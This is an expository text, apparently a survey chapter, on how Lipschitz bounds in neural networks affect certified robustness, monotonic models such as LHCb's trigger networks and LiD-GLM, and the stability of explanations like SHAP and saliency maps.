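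The result extends to more than two classes. If the classes overlap, a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can still approximate the best possible classifier on all but an arbitrarily small share of inputs.

Béthune and colleagues showed experimentally that the constraint restricts decisions very little in practice. They trained one such network to reproduce a boundary shaped like a Koch snowflake, a curve with spikes upon spikes. They trained another, with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, after assigning the labels at random. It reached 99.96% accuracy, even though there was no rule behind the labels for a person to discover.

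The argument doesn't apply to regression, where the output itself is the answer. Dividing every predicted house price by 100 would make the predictions wrong. Béthune and colleagues accept that a limit on L restricts what such a model can represent. Because the scale of the output matters, the interval around a known output has a definite meaning when the output is a price or a probability.

Rescaling a classifier's scores does not change the ratio of margin to L, which is the radius. In the lending example, dividing the scores by 100 turns the margin into 0.0012 and L into 0.003, and the radius is still 0.4. A developer who wants to show that a classifier is stable should therefore report the radii of typical inputs rather than its Lipschitz constant.

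A limit on L affects a classifier's decisions once training also rewards margins of a certain size. Béthune and colleagues illustrated this with artificial data in which each class consisted of two clusters, one with 90% of the cases and the other with 10%. Their training loss multiplied the scores by an adjustable temperature, and changing the temperature has the same effect as changing L. The network learned the small clusters at high temperatures but treated them as noise at low ones. A classifier can therefore be smooth because it ignores small groups, and someone who predicts its outputs from the majority's cases will then predict them correctly even where the model misclassifies the minority.

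Maximizing the average margin can ruin a classifier's accuracy. Béthune and colleagues proved that for some pairs of classes with no overlap, the function with the highest average margin for a Lipschitz constant of 1 is barely more accurate than random guessing. Here, margins count as negative where the function predicts the wrong class.

### Distances that do not match meaning

The interval and the radius both depend on how the user measures distance. They help a person predict outputs only if inputs that seem similar to the person are also close by that measure.

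The 2-norm is often a poor measure of how different two images look to a person. Suppose a black image of 28 by 28 pixels contains a white vertical line, one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall, where black is 0 and white is 1. Shifting the line one pixel to the right changes 40 pixels, so the distance is √40, or about 6.3. Erasing the line changes only 20 pixels, a distance of about 4.5. A person would hardly notice the shift, but the bound allows the output to change more when the line is shifted than when it is erased.

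*Monge's Optimal Transport Distance for Image Classification* (2016) describes an early remedy called tangent distance. It approximates small shifts, rotations and similar changes by adding a few fixed patterns to the image in adjustable amounts, then takes the smallest distance to the other image that these adjustments allow. Another option is the earth mover's distance, which measures how much brightness has to move, and how far, to turn one image into the other, so a small shift produces only a small distance.

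The envelopes can be computed with any of these distances, given the distances to known cases and a valid L. Finding that L for a deep network is harder. Spectral normalisation and orthogonal layers limit the Lipschitz constant in the 2-norm, but they give no comparable guarantee for the earth mover's distance.

With text, counting word edits can put a sentence closer to its opposite than to its paraphrase. Changing "The film was good" to "The film was not good" takes one insertion, while changing it to "I enjoyed watching it" takes four replacements because the two sentences share no words.

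Brau and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Abad Rocamora and colleagues that limits a language classifier's Lipschitz constant in a distance of this kind and certifies that its decisions won't change within a certain number of edits. If the edits were whole words, a radius of one around "The film was good" would guarantee that inserting "not" leaves the classification unchanged. A classifier that judges whether reviews are favourable would then be wrong about one of the two sentences. A larger radius is therefore an improvement only if every input inside it should get the same classification.

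Tabular data also requires a choice of how to measure distance between inputs. A lender has to decide how many dollars of income should count as much as one missed payment, and that determines which applicants count as similar under the bound. The bound doesn't establish whether treating similar applicants alike justifies a decision.

### Too few known cases nearby

Even with a good distance, the interval is informative only when a known case is close enough, which becomes rare as the number of features grows. Suppose features vary evenly and independently between 0 and 1, and count a known case as close if every feature is within 0.1 of the new input's. With two features, about 4% of known cases are close to a typical input. With ten features, the share is about one in ten million.

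An image can have thousands of features. A CIFAR-10 photograph, for example, has 3,072 values. If two photographs differ by a tenth of the brightness range in every value, the distance between them is about 5.5, even though they could be the same picture at two brightness settings.

The winning class led by about 0.34 on the CIFAR-10 image for which Brau and colleagues report a certified radius of 0.24. With a constant of 1, that lead can change by as much as 7.8 over a distance of 5.5, so the network's classification of the first picture doesn't guarantee how it will classify the brighter one.

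More known cases would help, but the number required can be absurd. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, calculated how many would be enough for nearest-neighbour classification. They assumed that all features lie between 0 and 1, and that some perfect classifier keeps its decisions when every feature changes by up to δ. With d features, they showed that

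37 · ⌈1/δ⌉^d

known cases are enough for 99% accuracy even when someone changes each feature by up to δ/2. (The brackets mean rounding up.) The proof relies on having a known case within δ of nearly every new one. If δ = 0.5, ten features require about 38,000 cases. For 3,072 features, the formula gives more than 10^926.

That number is sufficient but may not be necessary, so Prach and Lampert also constructed problems that every learning method needs exponentially many cases to solve. Each input has many features equal to +1 or −1 and one very small feature. The sign of the small feature gives the class, so an accurate classifier is easy to learn. But a tiny change can erase that feature, so a classifier that has to withstand such changes must compute the class from the other features, which determine it through an arbitrary rule.

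A classifier with guaranteed stability exists, but with as few as 27 features, nobody can find it from a million known cases. The 26 large features have about 67 million combinations. A million cases cover at most 1.5% of them, and any method can only guess how to classify the rest.

This is a worst case, and real images are more orderly. According to Brau and colleagues' summary of later measurements on CIFAR-10, doubling the training data adds about 5% to certified accuracy. Prach and Lampert found a milder version of the small feature in CIFAR-10. Some directions in the space of images contain very little of the variation between photographs, yet networks given only those directions still classified well. An ordinary network may therefore rely on patterns too faint for a person to use in predicting its outputs, but a network can't rely on them if its decisions must stay the same whenever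 an input changes by less than a fixed distance.

The bound is also a statistically weak assumption. Von Luxburg and Bousquet considered two random samples of n cases each from a cube with d dimensions, where d is at least 3. They showed that the largest possible difference between the average outputs of a function with constant 1 on the two samples shrinks only in proportion to 1/n^(1/d). Halving it takes eight times as many cases in three dimensions and about a thousand times as many in ten. Predicting from known cases and a Lipschitz bound therefore works best for models with few features, which people can also understand in other ways.

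### Distance in a learned feature space

One response is to compare images by the features a trained network computes from them instead of by their pixels. *OCCAM* (2024), which estimates a classifier's accuracy on an image from similar images, reports that the distance to an image's nearest neighbour in feature space shrinks quickly as the sample grows. This held for three networks and three distance measures, probably because the features of real images occupy only a small part of the space.

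Khosravani (2026), in *Selective Prediction from Agreement*, combined this idea with the envelopes. An encoder network turned each test image into 512 numbers, and a small classifier with a bounded Lipschitz constant used these numbers to choose among ten classes. Khosravani then revealed the true labels of a few test images and asked which other labels followed.

If a labelled image has margin m and the margins of all classes share a Lipschitz constant L, then any image within m/L of it in feature space must get the same label. This holds for every classifier whose margins have the same constant and are at least as large at the labelled images. For an image outside all these regions, the method makes no prediction.

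The table shows the share of test images for which it gave an answer. There were 10,000 test images from CIFAR-10 and 26,032 from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

| Images and share labelled | Labelled images chosen to have many neighbours | Chosen at random | Chosen to be far apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.5% | 80.4% | 51.5% | 13.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 85.3% | 85.3% | 42.1% |
| SVHN, 0.5% | 77.9% | 68.2% | 33.6% |
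| SVHN, 5% | 60.8% | 84.4% | 58.0% |

Fifty well-chosen labels were enough to determine the classifier's decisions on four-fifths of the CIFAR-10 images, which would be impossible with pixel distances. More labels did not always help, because Khosravani retrained the classifier each time, which changed its margins and constants. The labels were also not the only source of information, since the encoder had been trained on the datasets' separate training images.

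The guarantee is limited to distances between features. The encoder has no useful Lipschitz bound, so an invisible change to the pixels may move an image a long way in feature space. The guarantee also ensures only that the classifiers agree with one another, and they can agree on a wrong label. A person also can't check the distance by looking at the images. If two photographs seem unrelated but their features are close, the bound correctly predicts that they get the same label, but it doesn't explain why the encoder gave them similar features.

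Limiting the encoder's Lipschitz constant restores part of the guarantee. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019) proposes nearest-neighbour classification on the features of such a network. Suppose the encoder's constant is 1, and the nearest known image in feature space is at distance 0.3 for the predicted class and 0.9 for any other class. A change of length r to the pixels moves the features by at most r, so the first distance can grow by at most r and the second can shrink by at most r. The two distances can't become equal until r reaches 0.3, so the prediction is certified against any pixel change shorter than that.

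An encoder with a Lipschitz constant of 1 only partly corrects the mismatch between distance and meaning. It can bring inputs closer together, so it can learn to place a shifted line next to the original, but it can't move any two inputs farther apart than they already were. Inputs that are close in the original distance but mean opposite things, such as a sentence and its negation, therefore stay close in feature space. An encoder with a larger constant can separate them, but the certified radius shrinks in proportion.

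## Limiting how far a network departs from a simple model

A Lipschitz bound on a whole model limits how much an output can change but not in which direction. A loan applicant who knows that one more unit of income can move their score by at most 0.5 still doesn't know whether it would raise or lower the score. A bound can also determine the direction if the model combines a simple formula with a network that corrects it, and the bound applies only to the network.

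Suppose a model is the sum of a linear formula and a network g:

f(x) = 2x₁ + 3x₂ + g(x)

and g's slope with respect to each feature never exceeds c = 0.5 in size. If x₁ rises by one unit while x₂ stays the same, the formula adds 2 to the output, and the network adds or subtracts at most 0.5. The output therefore rises by between 1.5 and 2.5 from any starting point, even if nobody understands g. With c = 2.5, the change could be anything from −0.5 to 4.5, and the coefficient would no longer determine the direction.

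### Guaranteeing a direction

Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, set the coefficient equal to the bound, so that the network can cancel a feature's effect but never reverse it. They call the result a Lipschitz monotonic network. The user picks the features that should never lower the output, such as past bankruptcies in a model of loan default, and the model computes

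f(x) = g(x) + λ · (sum of the chosen features)

where λ is a limit on g's Lipschitz constant in the 1-norm. Changing one feature by t moves the input a distance of t, so g's slope with respect to any feature lies between −λ and λ. The added sum contributes a slope of exactly λ for each chosen feature, which brings the total to between 0 and 2λ. If a feature should never raise the output, as with credit score in the default model, the formula subtracts it instead.

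The 2-norm would also keep these slopes from going negative, but it would prevent several of them from being small at once. With λ = 1 and two chosen features, the model's slopes can both be zero only if g has a slope of −1 in each feature, which gives a gradient of length √2, above the limit of 1. If the model's two slopes are equal, they can't be smaller than about 0.29, and with 16 chosen features the minimum rises to 0.75. Under the 1-norm, the Lipschitz constant depends only on g's steepest slope in any single feature, so the model can have any combination of slopes from 0 to 2λ.

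The 1-norm limit is also easy to impose. The bound is again a product over the layers, but each factor is simpler to compute than a spectral norm. The factor is the largest absolute weight for the first layer, and the largest sum of absolute weights entering any one unit for each later layer. Nolte and colleagues use GroupSort rather than ReLU between the layers because g must sometimes reach the maximum slope the limit allows to cancel the added term.

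The direction of a feature's effect holds for every input, including inputs unlike the training data. Nolte and colleagues showed this with noisy data on a single feature. Beyond the last data points, the outputs of ordinary networks were unpredictable and sometimes turned downwards, while those of the monotonic networks never fell. The direction also holds for any λ, so a user can safely raise λ to allow steeper effects. But the slope can be zero, so the guarantee doesn't show whether a feature affects the output at all. It also doesn't show that the data support the direction, because the user chose it before training and the network would keep it even if the data showed the opposite trend.

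Nolte and colleagues compared their networks with earlier monotonic methods on six public datasets. One of these, COMPAS, has 6,172 records and is used to predict whether a person will reoffend within two years. The prediction had to be monotonic in four of the 13 features. The main competing method, published by Liu and colleagues in 2020, penalizes slopes of the wrong sign during training, then checks the finished network with integer programming. If the network fails the check, training starts again with a stronger penalty.

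| Dataset and measure | Lipschitz monotonic network | Earlier monotonic method |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, accuracy | 69.3% (37 parameters) | 68.8% (23,112 parameters) |
| Loan defaults, accuracy | 65.4% (753) | 65.2% (8,502) |
| Chest X-rays, accuracy | 70.0% (1,043) | 66.3% (12,792) |
| Heart disease, accuracy | 89.6% | 86% |
| Comments on blog posts, error | 0.160 (2,225) | 0.158 (8,492) |
| Car fuel economy, squared error | 7.58 | 8.81 |

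Most of the differences in accuracy are small, but the models differ substantially in size. Networks that used only the most important features were smaller still. One with 69 parameters reached 65.3% accuracy on loan defaults, and one with 177 lowered the error on blog comments to 0.155. Since all these methods are monotonic, the comparison doesn't measure how much monotonicity reduces accuracy. A model with 37 parameters is simulatable in the strict sense because it is small, not because of its Lipschitz bound.

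Newer designs have matched these results without a Lipschitz constraint. Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, report 69.6% on COMPAS for a network that adds up increasing curves with positive weights. Increasing curves can't produce a decreasing sum, so the direction of each effect is again certain, a property they call functional transparency. A Lipschitz bound adds a limit on the size of the effect, since increasing a chosen feature by one unit can't raise the output by more than 2λ.

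### The trigger at LHCb

The same researchers first developed the design for use at LHCb, an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator near Geneva. Protons collide visibly in the detector about 30 million times a second, and LHCb can store only about 100,000 of these. A system called the trigger selects which ones to keep in real time, and the rest cannot be recovered.

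Kitouni, Nolte and Williams (2021), in *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks*, describe using this method to find particles that contain a beauty or charm quark. Many of these particles travel a measurable distance, about a centimetre, before they decay, so the trigger looks for pairs of tracks that begin away from the collision point and have high momentum perpendicular to the beam.

An ordinary network trained on simulated collisions learned to reject pairs that began very far away. This worked best on the training data, because few known particles of this kind live that long, and many of the distant pairs came from particles that had hit the detector itself. But it was wrong for the physicists, who particularly want to study the longest-lived particles. An undiscovered particle might live longer still, and the training data can't include examples of every such particle.

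Kitouni and colleagues built in the rule that "outliers are better" by making the network monotonic in momentum and in displacement from the collision point. They call the network interpretable because physicists know that, other things being equal, more displacement never lowers the score. They do not mean that anyone can read the weights or work out why the network kept a particular collision. *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025) doesn't call this trigger interpretable and instead credits it with robustness and "physically motivated inductive biases", which is a more exact description.

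Decision trees can follow the same rule, and Kitouni and colleagues found that a monotonic set of trees also kept the long-lived particles. But a tree's score changes in jumps, so the share of particles it keeps can change abruptly at certain momenta, which makes the momentum distribution harder to measure. The Lipschitz network gave a smooth boundary and ran four times as fast as the trees that LHCb had planned to use. In a simplified version with two features, both monotonic methods kept a few per cent fewer of the wanted particles overall than the unconstrained network did.

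The bound also lets physicists limit the effect of measurement errors. In *Development of the Topological Trigger for LHCb Run 3*, Schulte, Delaney and colleagues (2023) chose λ = 1.75 for a trigger that examines pairs of tracks and λ = 2.0 for one that examines groups of three. At these values, the triggers found many of the simulated decays, and errors of the detector's usual size could not change the score much.

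The monotonic guarantee holds only when all other features stay the same, and in real data they often don't. Kitouni and colleagues warn about the extreme case in which x₂ always equals −x₁. Suppose the model's slopes are 0.2 for x₁ and 1.5 for x₂. Whenever x₁ rises by 1, x₂ falls by 1, and the output falls by 1.3. Cases with a higher x₁ therefore always score lower, even though the model is monotonic in both features.

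A milder version of this occurred at LHCb, where the trigger for pairs is monotonic in only four of its nine features. In *Applications of Lipschitz neural networks to the Run 3 LHCb trigger system*, Delaney, Schulte and colleagues (2023) tested this trigger on simulated decays. It kept more of the most displaced particles than an unconstrained network did, but the share it kept fell slightly at the greatest distances, because particles that travel so far can look more like background in the other five features. The monotonicity rule therefore does not guarantee that particles with more displacement always have a better chance of selection.

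LHCb's newest networks of this type identify muons and electrons. In *Real-time lepton identification at LHCb in Run 3 using Lipschitz neural networks*, Casais Vidal, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give robustness and speed as their reasons for the bound and make no claim about interpretability. They compared the networks with otherwise identical ones whose bounds were too loose to matter. The two versions performed equally well under normal conditions, but when a simulated fault shifted two muon detectors by 20 mm in opposite directions, the constrained network recognised 83% of muons and the other 75%. A tighter bound would have reduced accuracy under normal conditions, so they did not use one.

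### Keeping coefficients readable

Linear regression gives the size of each effect as well as its direction. Several designs are meant to preserve this information while using a network to capture what the linear formula misses.

*Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018), an early approach, proposes models of the form f(x) = θ(x) · x, in which a network computes the coefficients θ from the input. Training encourages the coefficients to change slowly, so near any given input they should work like those of a linear model. But a coefficient that changes with its own feature differs from the slope. If θ(x) = 1 − 0.1x, the coefficient at x = 8 is 0.2, while the slope is 1 − 0.2 · 8 = −0.6, so the output falls as x increases even though the positive coefficient suggests it would rise.

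*NIMO* (2025) avoids this by multiplying each fixed coefficient by a correction that depends only on the other features. When every other feature is at its average, increasing feature j by one unit changes the prediction by exactly j's coefficient. The effect can differ in other cases. A bound on the network instead gives a range for the effect that applies in every case.

Splittgerber, Koenen and colleagues (2026), in *LiD-GLM*, use such a bound. They start from the generalized linear model, or GLM, a family that includes linear and logistic regression. A GLM adds up the weighted features to get a number η, then converts η into a prediction such as the probability of a stroke. LiD-GLM lets a network shift each feature before the weighting:

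η = β₀ + β₁(x₁ + ν₁(x)) + … + βₖ(xₖ + νₖ(x))

The network ν has one output for each feature, and each output can depend on all the features, so the user doesn't have to specify in advance which features interact. The user sets an upper limit on the Lipschitz constant of ν. If the limit is 0, the model is an ordinary GLM, and as the limit grows, the model approaches an unconstrained network. If the limit is below 1, each adjusted feature xᵢ + νᵢ(x) rises when xᵢ alone rises, because νᵢ(x) changes by less than xᵢ does.

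LiD-GLM can also include a second network that reshapes the random variation around the prediction. This helped on a dataset of insurance costs, where the variation is strongly skewed. The second network preserves the order of the predictions, so a higher η still means a higher expected outcome.

Even with the Lipschitz limit, the coefficients are unidentifiable, meaning that different values can give the same predictions. Suppose β = 2 and the network computes ν(x) = 0.5x. The model is then 2(x + 0.5x) = 3x, which is the same as a model with β = 3 and no correction, so the reported effect of x could be either 2 or 3.

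Splittgerber and colleagues fix this after training with a step called orthogonalisation. They find the linear function of the features that best fits each network output on the training data, add it to the coefficients and subtract it from the network's output. In the example, the coefficient becomes 3 and the correction becomes 0. The predictions don't change, and the remaining correction is uncorrelated with every feature.

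They tested the step on the 20 best models from each of several splits of a dataset on cars. All the models predicted well, but before orthogonalisation their coefficients varied widely from model to model. Orthogonalisation greatly reduced this variation for every feature. On a larger dataset about strokes, it reduced the variation for only four of the nine features.

To show how much the network changed each feature, they define

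Rᵢ² = (variance of xᵢ) / (variance of xᵢ + νᵢ(x))

Since the correction is now uncorrelated with the feature, their variances add. If the feature has a variance of 1 and its correction 0.25, R² is 1/1.25 = 0.8. An R² of 1 means that the network left the feature unchanged.

### Results on cars and strokes

The Cars dataset records the fuel economy of 398 cars, of which Splittgerber and colleagues used 385. They limited the network's Lipschitz constant to 0.99. The finished network was small enough for them to compute its exact constant, which was 0.522. So the network departed from the linear model by little more than half as much as they had allowed, which they could not have known from the bound.

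The table shows the coefficients for four of the features, in miles per gallon per standard deviation.

| | Cylinders | Horsepower | Acceleration | Model year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | −2.46 | −3.29 | −1.41 | 2.47 |
| LiD-GLM | −3.00 | −2.49 | −1.31 | 2.57 |
| R² | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The two remaining features, which record where a car was made, had R² values of 0.96 and 0.94. LiD-GLM fitted held-out cars better than the linear model did, and in its fit the effect of horsepower depended on the number of cylinders. This interaction was stronger in an unconstrained network, where it implied that cars with eight cylinders use less fuel than cars with six, a result Splittgerber and colleagues considered suspicious. In this case, the limit seems to have excluded an implausible pattern while still allowing a plausible interaction.

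A low limit worked much less well on the Stroke data, which cover 40,849 patients. The best predictions came with limits of about 13 to 15, and 15 was the highest value tested. With a limit of 14, the correction to a feature can change 14 times as fast as the feature itself, so the coefficient guarantees almost nothing. A limit of 1.16 gave clearly better predictions than logistic regression, but worse ones than the higher limits. Users of such data have to choose between reliable coefficients and the best predictions.

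The coefficients from the Stroke data also changed a lot when Splittgerber and colleagues let them vary during training. The coefficient for heart disease rose from 1.13 in the logistic regression to 3.76, and the one for having ever been married rose from 0.87 to 5.33. They point out that R² compares each adjusted feature with the original feature under these new coefficients. A high R² therefore doesn't mean that the original regression was right.

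LiD-GLM can also serve as a check on a simpler model. On a clinical dataset that could not be published, it reproduced the GLM almost exactly, and the LiD-GLM paper suggests that a researcher could take such a result as a reason to keep the GLM. The result is weak evidence by itself, because training starts from the GLM's coefficients and may have stayed there.

### When a coefficient gives the wrong direction

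A constant below 1 ensures that each adjusted feature rises with the original one. It doesn't ensure that the prediction does, because a feature can also act through the corrections to other features. Suppose a lender's model uses income x₁ and savings x₂, both measured from the average and ranging from −2 to 2. The coefficients are 1 and 5. The network leaves income alone and adds 0.2 · x₁x₂ to savings:

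η = x₁ + 5(x₂ + 0.2 · x₁x₂) = x₁ + 5x₂ + x₁x₂

The network's slopes are 0.2 · x₂ and 0.2 · x₁, so its Lipschitz constant in the 2-norm is 0.2 · √8, or about 0.57. The slope of η with respect to income is 1 + x₂. Another unit of income therefore raises η by 3 for an applicant with savings of 2 but lowers it by 1 for an applicant with savings of −2, even though income's coefficient is positive and the Lipschitz constant is well below 1.

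Neither orthogonalisation nor R² would reveal the reversal. If the two features are independent and evenly spread, the product x₁x₂ is uncorrelated with both, so the coefficients stay at 1 and 5. R² is exactly 1 for income and about 0.95 for savings, as high as the values for the Cars data.

The reversal is possible because the coefficient for savings multiplies the correction. The network that the model actually adds to the linear formula is the sum of all the corrections, each times its coefficient. In the 2-norm, if ν has constant L, this sum can change the slope for any feature by up to

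L · √(β₁² + … + βₖ²)

The sign of a coefficient is certain only if the coefficient is larger than this limit. In the lending example, the limit is 0.57 · √26, or about 2.9. The coefficient for savings is larger than that, but the one for income is not. To guarantee the direction for income, L would have to be below about 0.2.

For the Cars model, the reported coefficients and the constant of 0.522 give a worst-case limit of about 3.9 miles per gallon. This is larger than the magnitude of the horsepower coefficient (−2.49), so even on the dataset that suits LiD-GLM best, the bound doesn't guarantee that more horsepower always lowers the predicted fuel economy.

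The Stroke data provide a real example of a misleading R². Body mass index had an R² of 1.0 after rounding, yet a plot of the average prediction against it was visibly curved. Part of the curve lay at values that few patients had. But Splittgerber and colleagues also found that the adjusted versions of hypertension, heart disease and marriage changed with body mass index when plotted against it. As with income in the lending example, the network had barely changed body mass index but had changed its effect through other features. R² measures only how much the network altered a feature, so it can miss how far that feature's effect departs from its coefficient.

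Orthogonalisation creates a further difficulty, because the user's limit applies to the network before this step. Suppose a single feature has β = 2 and the network's slope varies between −0.9 and 0.9. If the slope is negative where most of the training cases lie, the best-fitting line might have a slope of −0.5. Orthogonalisation moves that slope into the coefficient, which becomes 2 · (1 − 0.5) = 1. A user who applied the limit of 0.9 to this reported coefficient would expect an effect of at most 1 · (1 + 0.9) = 1.9. But where the network's slope is 0.9, the effect is 2 · (1 + 0.9) = 3.8. To get a guaranteed range, the user has to compute it from the original coefficients or find the Lipschitz constant of the correction that remains after orthogonalisation.

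The ranges also depend on the features' units, so Splittgerber and colleagues recommend scaling the features first.

All these methods assume features that mean something to the person reading the result. A guaranteed effect of between 1.5 and 2.5 per unit is useful if the feature is income but not if it is the brightness of one pixel. The chest X-ray model of Nolte and colleagues uses both kinds of feature, combining four facts about each patient with several hundred numbers that an image network computes from the X-ray. The guarantee covers only two of the four facts, so it does not help a doctor understand what the model found in the X-ray.

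## Which explanations become more stable when the model is smoother

Smoother models have more stable explanations only with some methods. A small Lipschitz constant limits how fast an explanation can change if the method compares the model's outputs, but not if it uses the model's gradients.

### How unstable explanations can be

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found their altered mastiff photograph with a procedure that works for any explanation method. For a given input x, they searched nearby for the input y with the largest ratio

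‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ / ‖x − y‖

where φ maps an input to its explanation. The largest ratio estimates the explanation's local Lipschitz constant. The estimate can be too low, because a search with 200 trials, or 40 for slow methods such as LIME and SHAP, may miss the worst case.

Small changes to images of handwritten digits altered the explanations from every method tested, LIME's most of all. For a linear classifier on artificial data, LIME and SHAP both gave stable explanations, but for a small neural network their explanations of neighbouring points varied considerably. Some other tests used random forests, which average many decision trees. A forest's output jumps at the trees' thresholds, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant and no smoothness guarantee could apply.

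In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) ran a similar search on 512 ImageNet photographs. They changed each pixel value by up to 8 brightness levels and required the predicted class to stay the same. Besides saliency maps, they tested Integrated Gradients, which averages the slopes along a straight line from a reference image to the actual one and multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. For one photograph of a trailer truck, which the network recognised correctly, a barely visible change moved the most important region in every map to a cloud above the truck.

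Even random noise that moved every pixel value up or down by 8 levels pushed more than 70% of the 1,000 most important pixels out of the top 1,000 on average. But the maps largely kept their overall shape, so this figure overstates how different they looked.

They also compared the direction in image space that changes the explanation fastest with the direction that changes the prediction score fastest. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the two directions tended to be nearly perpendicular. A network's explanations can therefore be fragile even when its predictions are stable.

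### Explanations built from differences between outputs

SHAP runs the model with various features hidden and compares the outputs, so a limit on how much outputs can change also limits how much SHAP values can change. Khan and colleagues proved this using a measure they call explainer astuteness. It is the probability that two random cases from the data, if they are at most r apart, get explanations at most λ times as far apart as the cases are. An astuteness of 1 means that every such pair meets the limit.

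Their theorem covers a model with d features and Lipschitz constant L, with distances measured in the p-norm. SHAP then has an astuteness of 1 at

λ = 2 · d^(1/p) · L

The proof relies on the fact that a feature's SHAP value is a weighted average of differences between two outputs, one with the feature present and one with it hidden, where the weights add up to 1. Suppose two inputs are a distance t apart. Hiding the same features in both can't move them farther apart, so each output in a difference changes by at most L · t between the two inputs. The difference therefore changes by at most 2L · t, and so does the weighted average. Since each of the d SHAP values changes by at most 2L · t, the whole list moves by at most d^(1/p) · 2L · t.

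Suppose a lending model has four features and a Lipschitz constant L = 0.3 in the 2-norm, and two applicants are 0.5 apart. Their scores differ by at most 0.15, their SHAP values for any one feature by at most 0.3, and their full lists of SHAP values by at most 0.6.

The limit is often far too high. For example, a linear model with 100 features that each have a weight of 0.1 has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the theorem gives λ = 20. If hiding a feature sets it to zero, each SHAP value is 0.1 times the feature, so the true constant of the explanation is 0.1, which is 200 times smaller.

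The theorem also holds when the model meets the Lipschitz limit only for most nearby pairs, but it then needs an extra assumption, because SHAP runs the model on inputs with hidden features. These inputs can look unlike real data, and a model that is smooth on complete photographs may be steep on photographs with parts hidden. A bound proven for all inputs covers both complete and partly hidden ones, but a constant estimated from real cases does not.

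Khan and colleagues derived similar limits for other methods. RISE scores a feature by the model's average output over random selections that include it. Because RISE doesn't subtract one output from another, its limit is half as large as SHAP's. Methods that hide one feature at a time have the same limit as SHAP.

To test the idea, they trained versions of a four-layer network with a strong limit, a weak limit or no limit on its layers' Lipschitz constants. The stronger the limit, the smaller the λ at which astuteness reached 1. They also checked their lower bound on seven datasets with four kinds of model. The measured astuteness was always above the bound, and the average gap ranged from 0.003 to 0.761 across cases. Astuteness can't exceed 1, so the bound was almost uninformative where the gap was 0.761.

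These tests used a loose definition of "nearby". Khan and colleagues set r to the median distance between training cases, so about half of all pairs counted as near. The results therefore apply more to broadly similar cases than to near-identical ones like the two mastiffs.

A smooth model does not always make LIME's explanations stable. For tabular data, LIME can sort each feature into bins before it fits its simple model. If one bin ends at an income of $50,000, applicants with incomes of $49,999 and $50,001 can get completely different explanations, however small the model's Lipschitz constant is. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that this version of LIME would not be astute for any model.

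### Why rescaling makes explanations look stable

Dividing a classifier's scores by 100 also divides its SHAP values by 100. Any measure that uses a fixed λ will then rate the explanations as more stable, even though the classifier makes the same decisions.

Suppose two applicants are a distance of 1 apart, and the SHAP values for income and debt are (3, −1) for the first and (−1, 3) for the second. The explanations are about 5.7 apart, so they fail the test at λ = 0.1. After the division they are about 0.057 apart and pass, but income still raises the first applicant's score and lowers the second's, and debt still does the opposite.

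Khan and colleagues compared their three networks at the same values of λ, so part of the improvement may come from outputs that vary less overall. The comparison can't separate this effect from better agreement about which features matter. This is less of a problem when the output has a fixed unit. If a model predicts house prices, a $10 change in a SHAP value really is small.

Simpson, Millar and colleagues (2024) proposed a score called normalised astuteness, which does not depend on the scale of the attributions, in *Probabilistic Lipschitzness and the Stable Rank for Comparing Explanation Models*. They increase λ until astuteness reaches 1, divide the λ axis by that final value, and take the area under the resulting curve. They treat a larger area as a sign of more robust explanations. If all the attributions shrink by a factor of 100, the final λ shrinks by the same factor and the area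 stays the same.

But the area no longer measures stability. For each pair of nearby inputs, divide the distance between the explanations by the distance between the inputs. The area then equals

1 − (average ratio) / (largest ratio)

If 999 pairs have a ratio of 1 and one pair has a ratio of 100, the score is about 0.99. If a developer then lowers that pair's ratio to 1, the explanations become more stable, but the score falls to 0.

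On handwritten digits, SHAP scored between 0.95 and 0.97 and LIME between 0.67 and 0.75. By the formula, SHAP's worst pair was 20 to 31 times as bad as its average pair, and LIME's was three to four times as bad. These scores don't show which method's explanations changed less.

A simpler way to avoid the problem of scale is to compare the directions of two attributions, or the order in which they rank the features. Later researchers have used rank-based scores on image models with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

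The proof of the SHAP theorem also gives a guarantee about ranking. Suppose one feature's SHAP value exceeds another's by g. Each value can change by at most 2L · t, so the gap can't close until the input has moved a distance of

t = g / (4L)

If an applicant's income has a SHAP value of 0.20, debt has 0.08 and the Lipschitz constant L is 0.3, income stays ahead of debt for every applicant within a distance of 0.1 of this one. Dividing the model's scores by 100 divides both L and the gap g between the two SHAP values by 100, so the distance doesn't change. A developer can therefore make an honest claim about stability by reporting this distance for the top-ranked features.

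### Explanations built from gradients

No comparable guarantee exists for saliency maps, which depend on the gradient. In the first section's example, 0.01 · sin(100x), the slope goes from 1 to −1 between x = 0 and x ≈ 0.031, even though L = 1. If hiding x means setting it to zero, the SHAP value of x equals the output, so over the same distance it only rises from 0 to 0.01 and returns to 0.

The Lipschitz constant L limits how much two gradients can differ. Neither can be longer than L, so they differ by at most 2L. But they can differ by that much even at points arbitrarily close together, as the gradients of the absolute value function do on either side of zero.

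Some published theorems seem to contradict this, but their bounds depend on the distance between inputs. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020) describes the Lipschitz constant of a saliency map as proportional to L, but its proof divides 2L by the distance between two inputs, so the bound grows without limit as the inputs get closer. Simpson and colleagues give a similar bound for SmoothGrad, 2L divided by the smallest distance between any two data points. If the closest points are 0.001 apart, the bound is 2,000L, and it does not cover inputs closer together than that.

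In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019), Dombrowski and colleagues showed that someone can alter an image to produce a chosen explanation. They adjusted a photograph of a dog until its explanation matched that of a photograph of a cat. At each step, they reduced the difference between the two explanations and penalised any change in the network's output. Another of their target maps was an image of the words "this explanation was manipulated".

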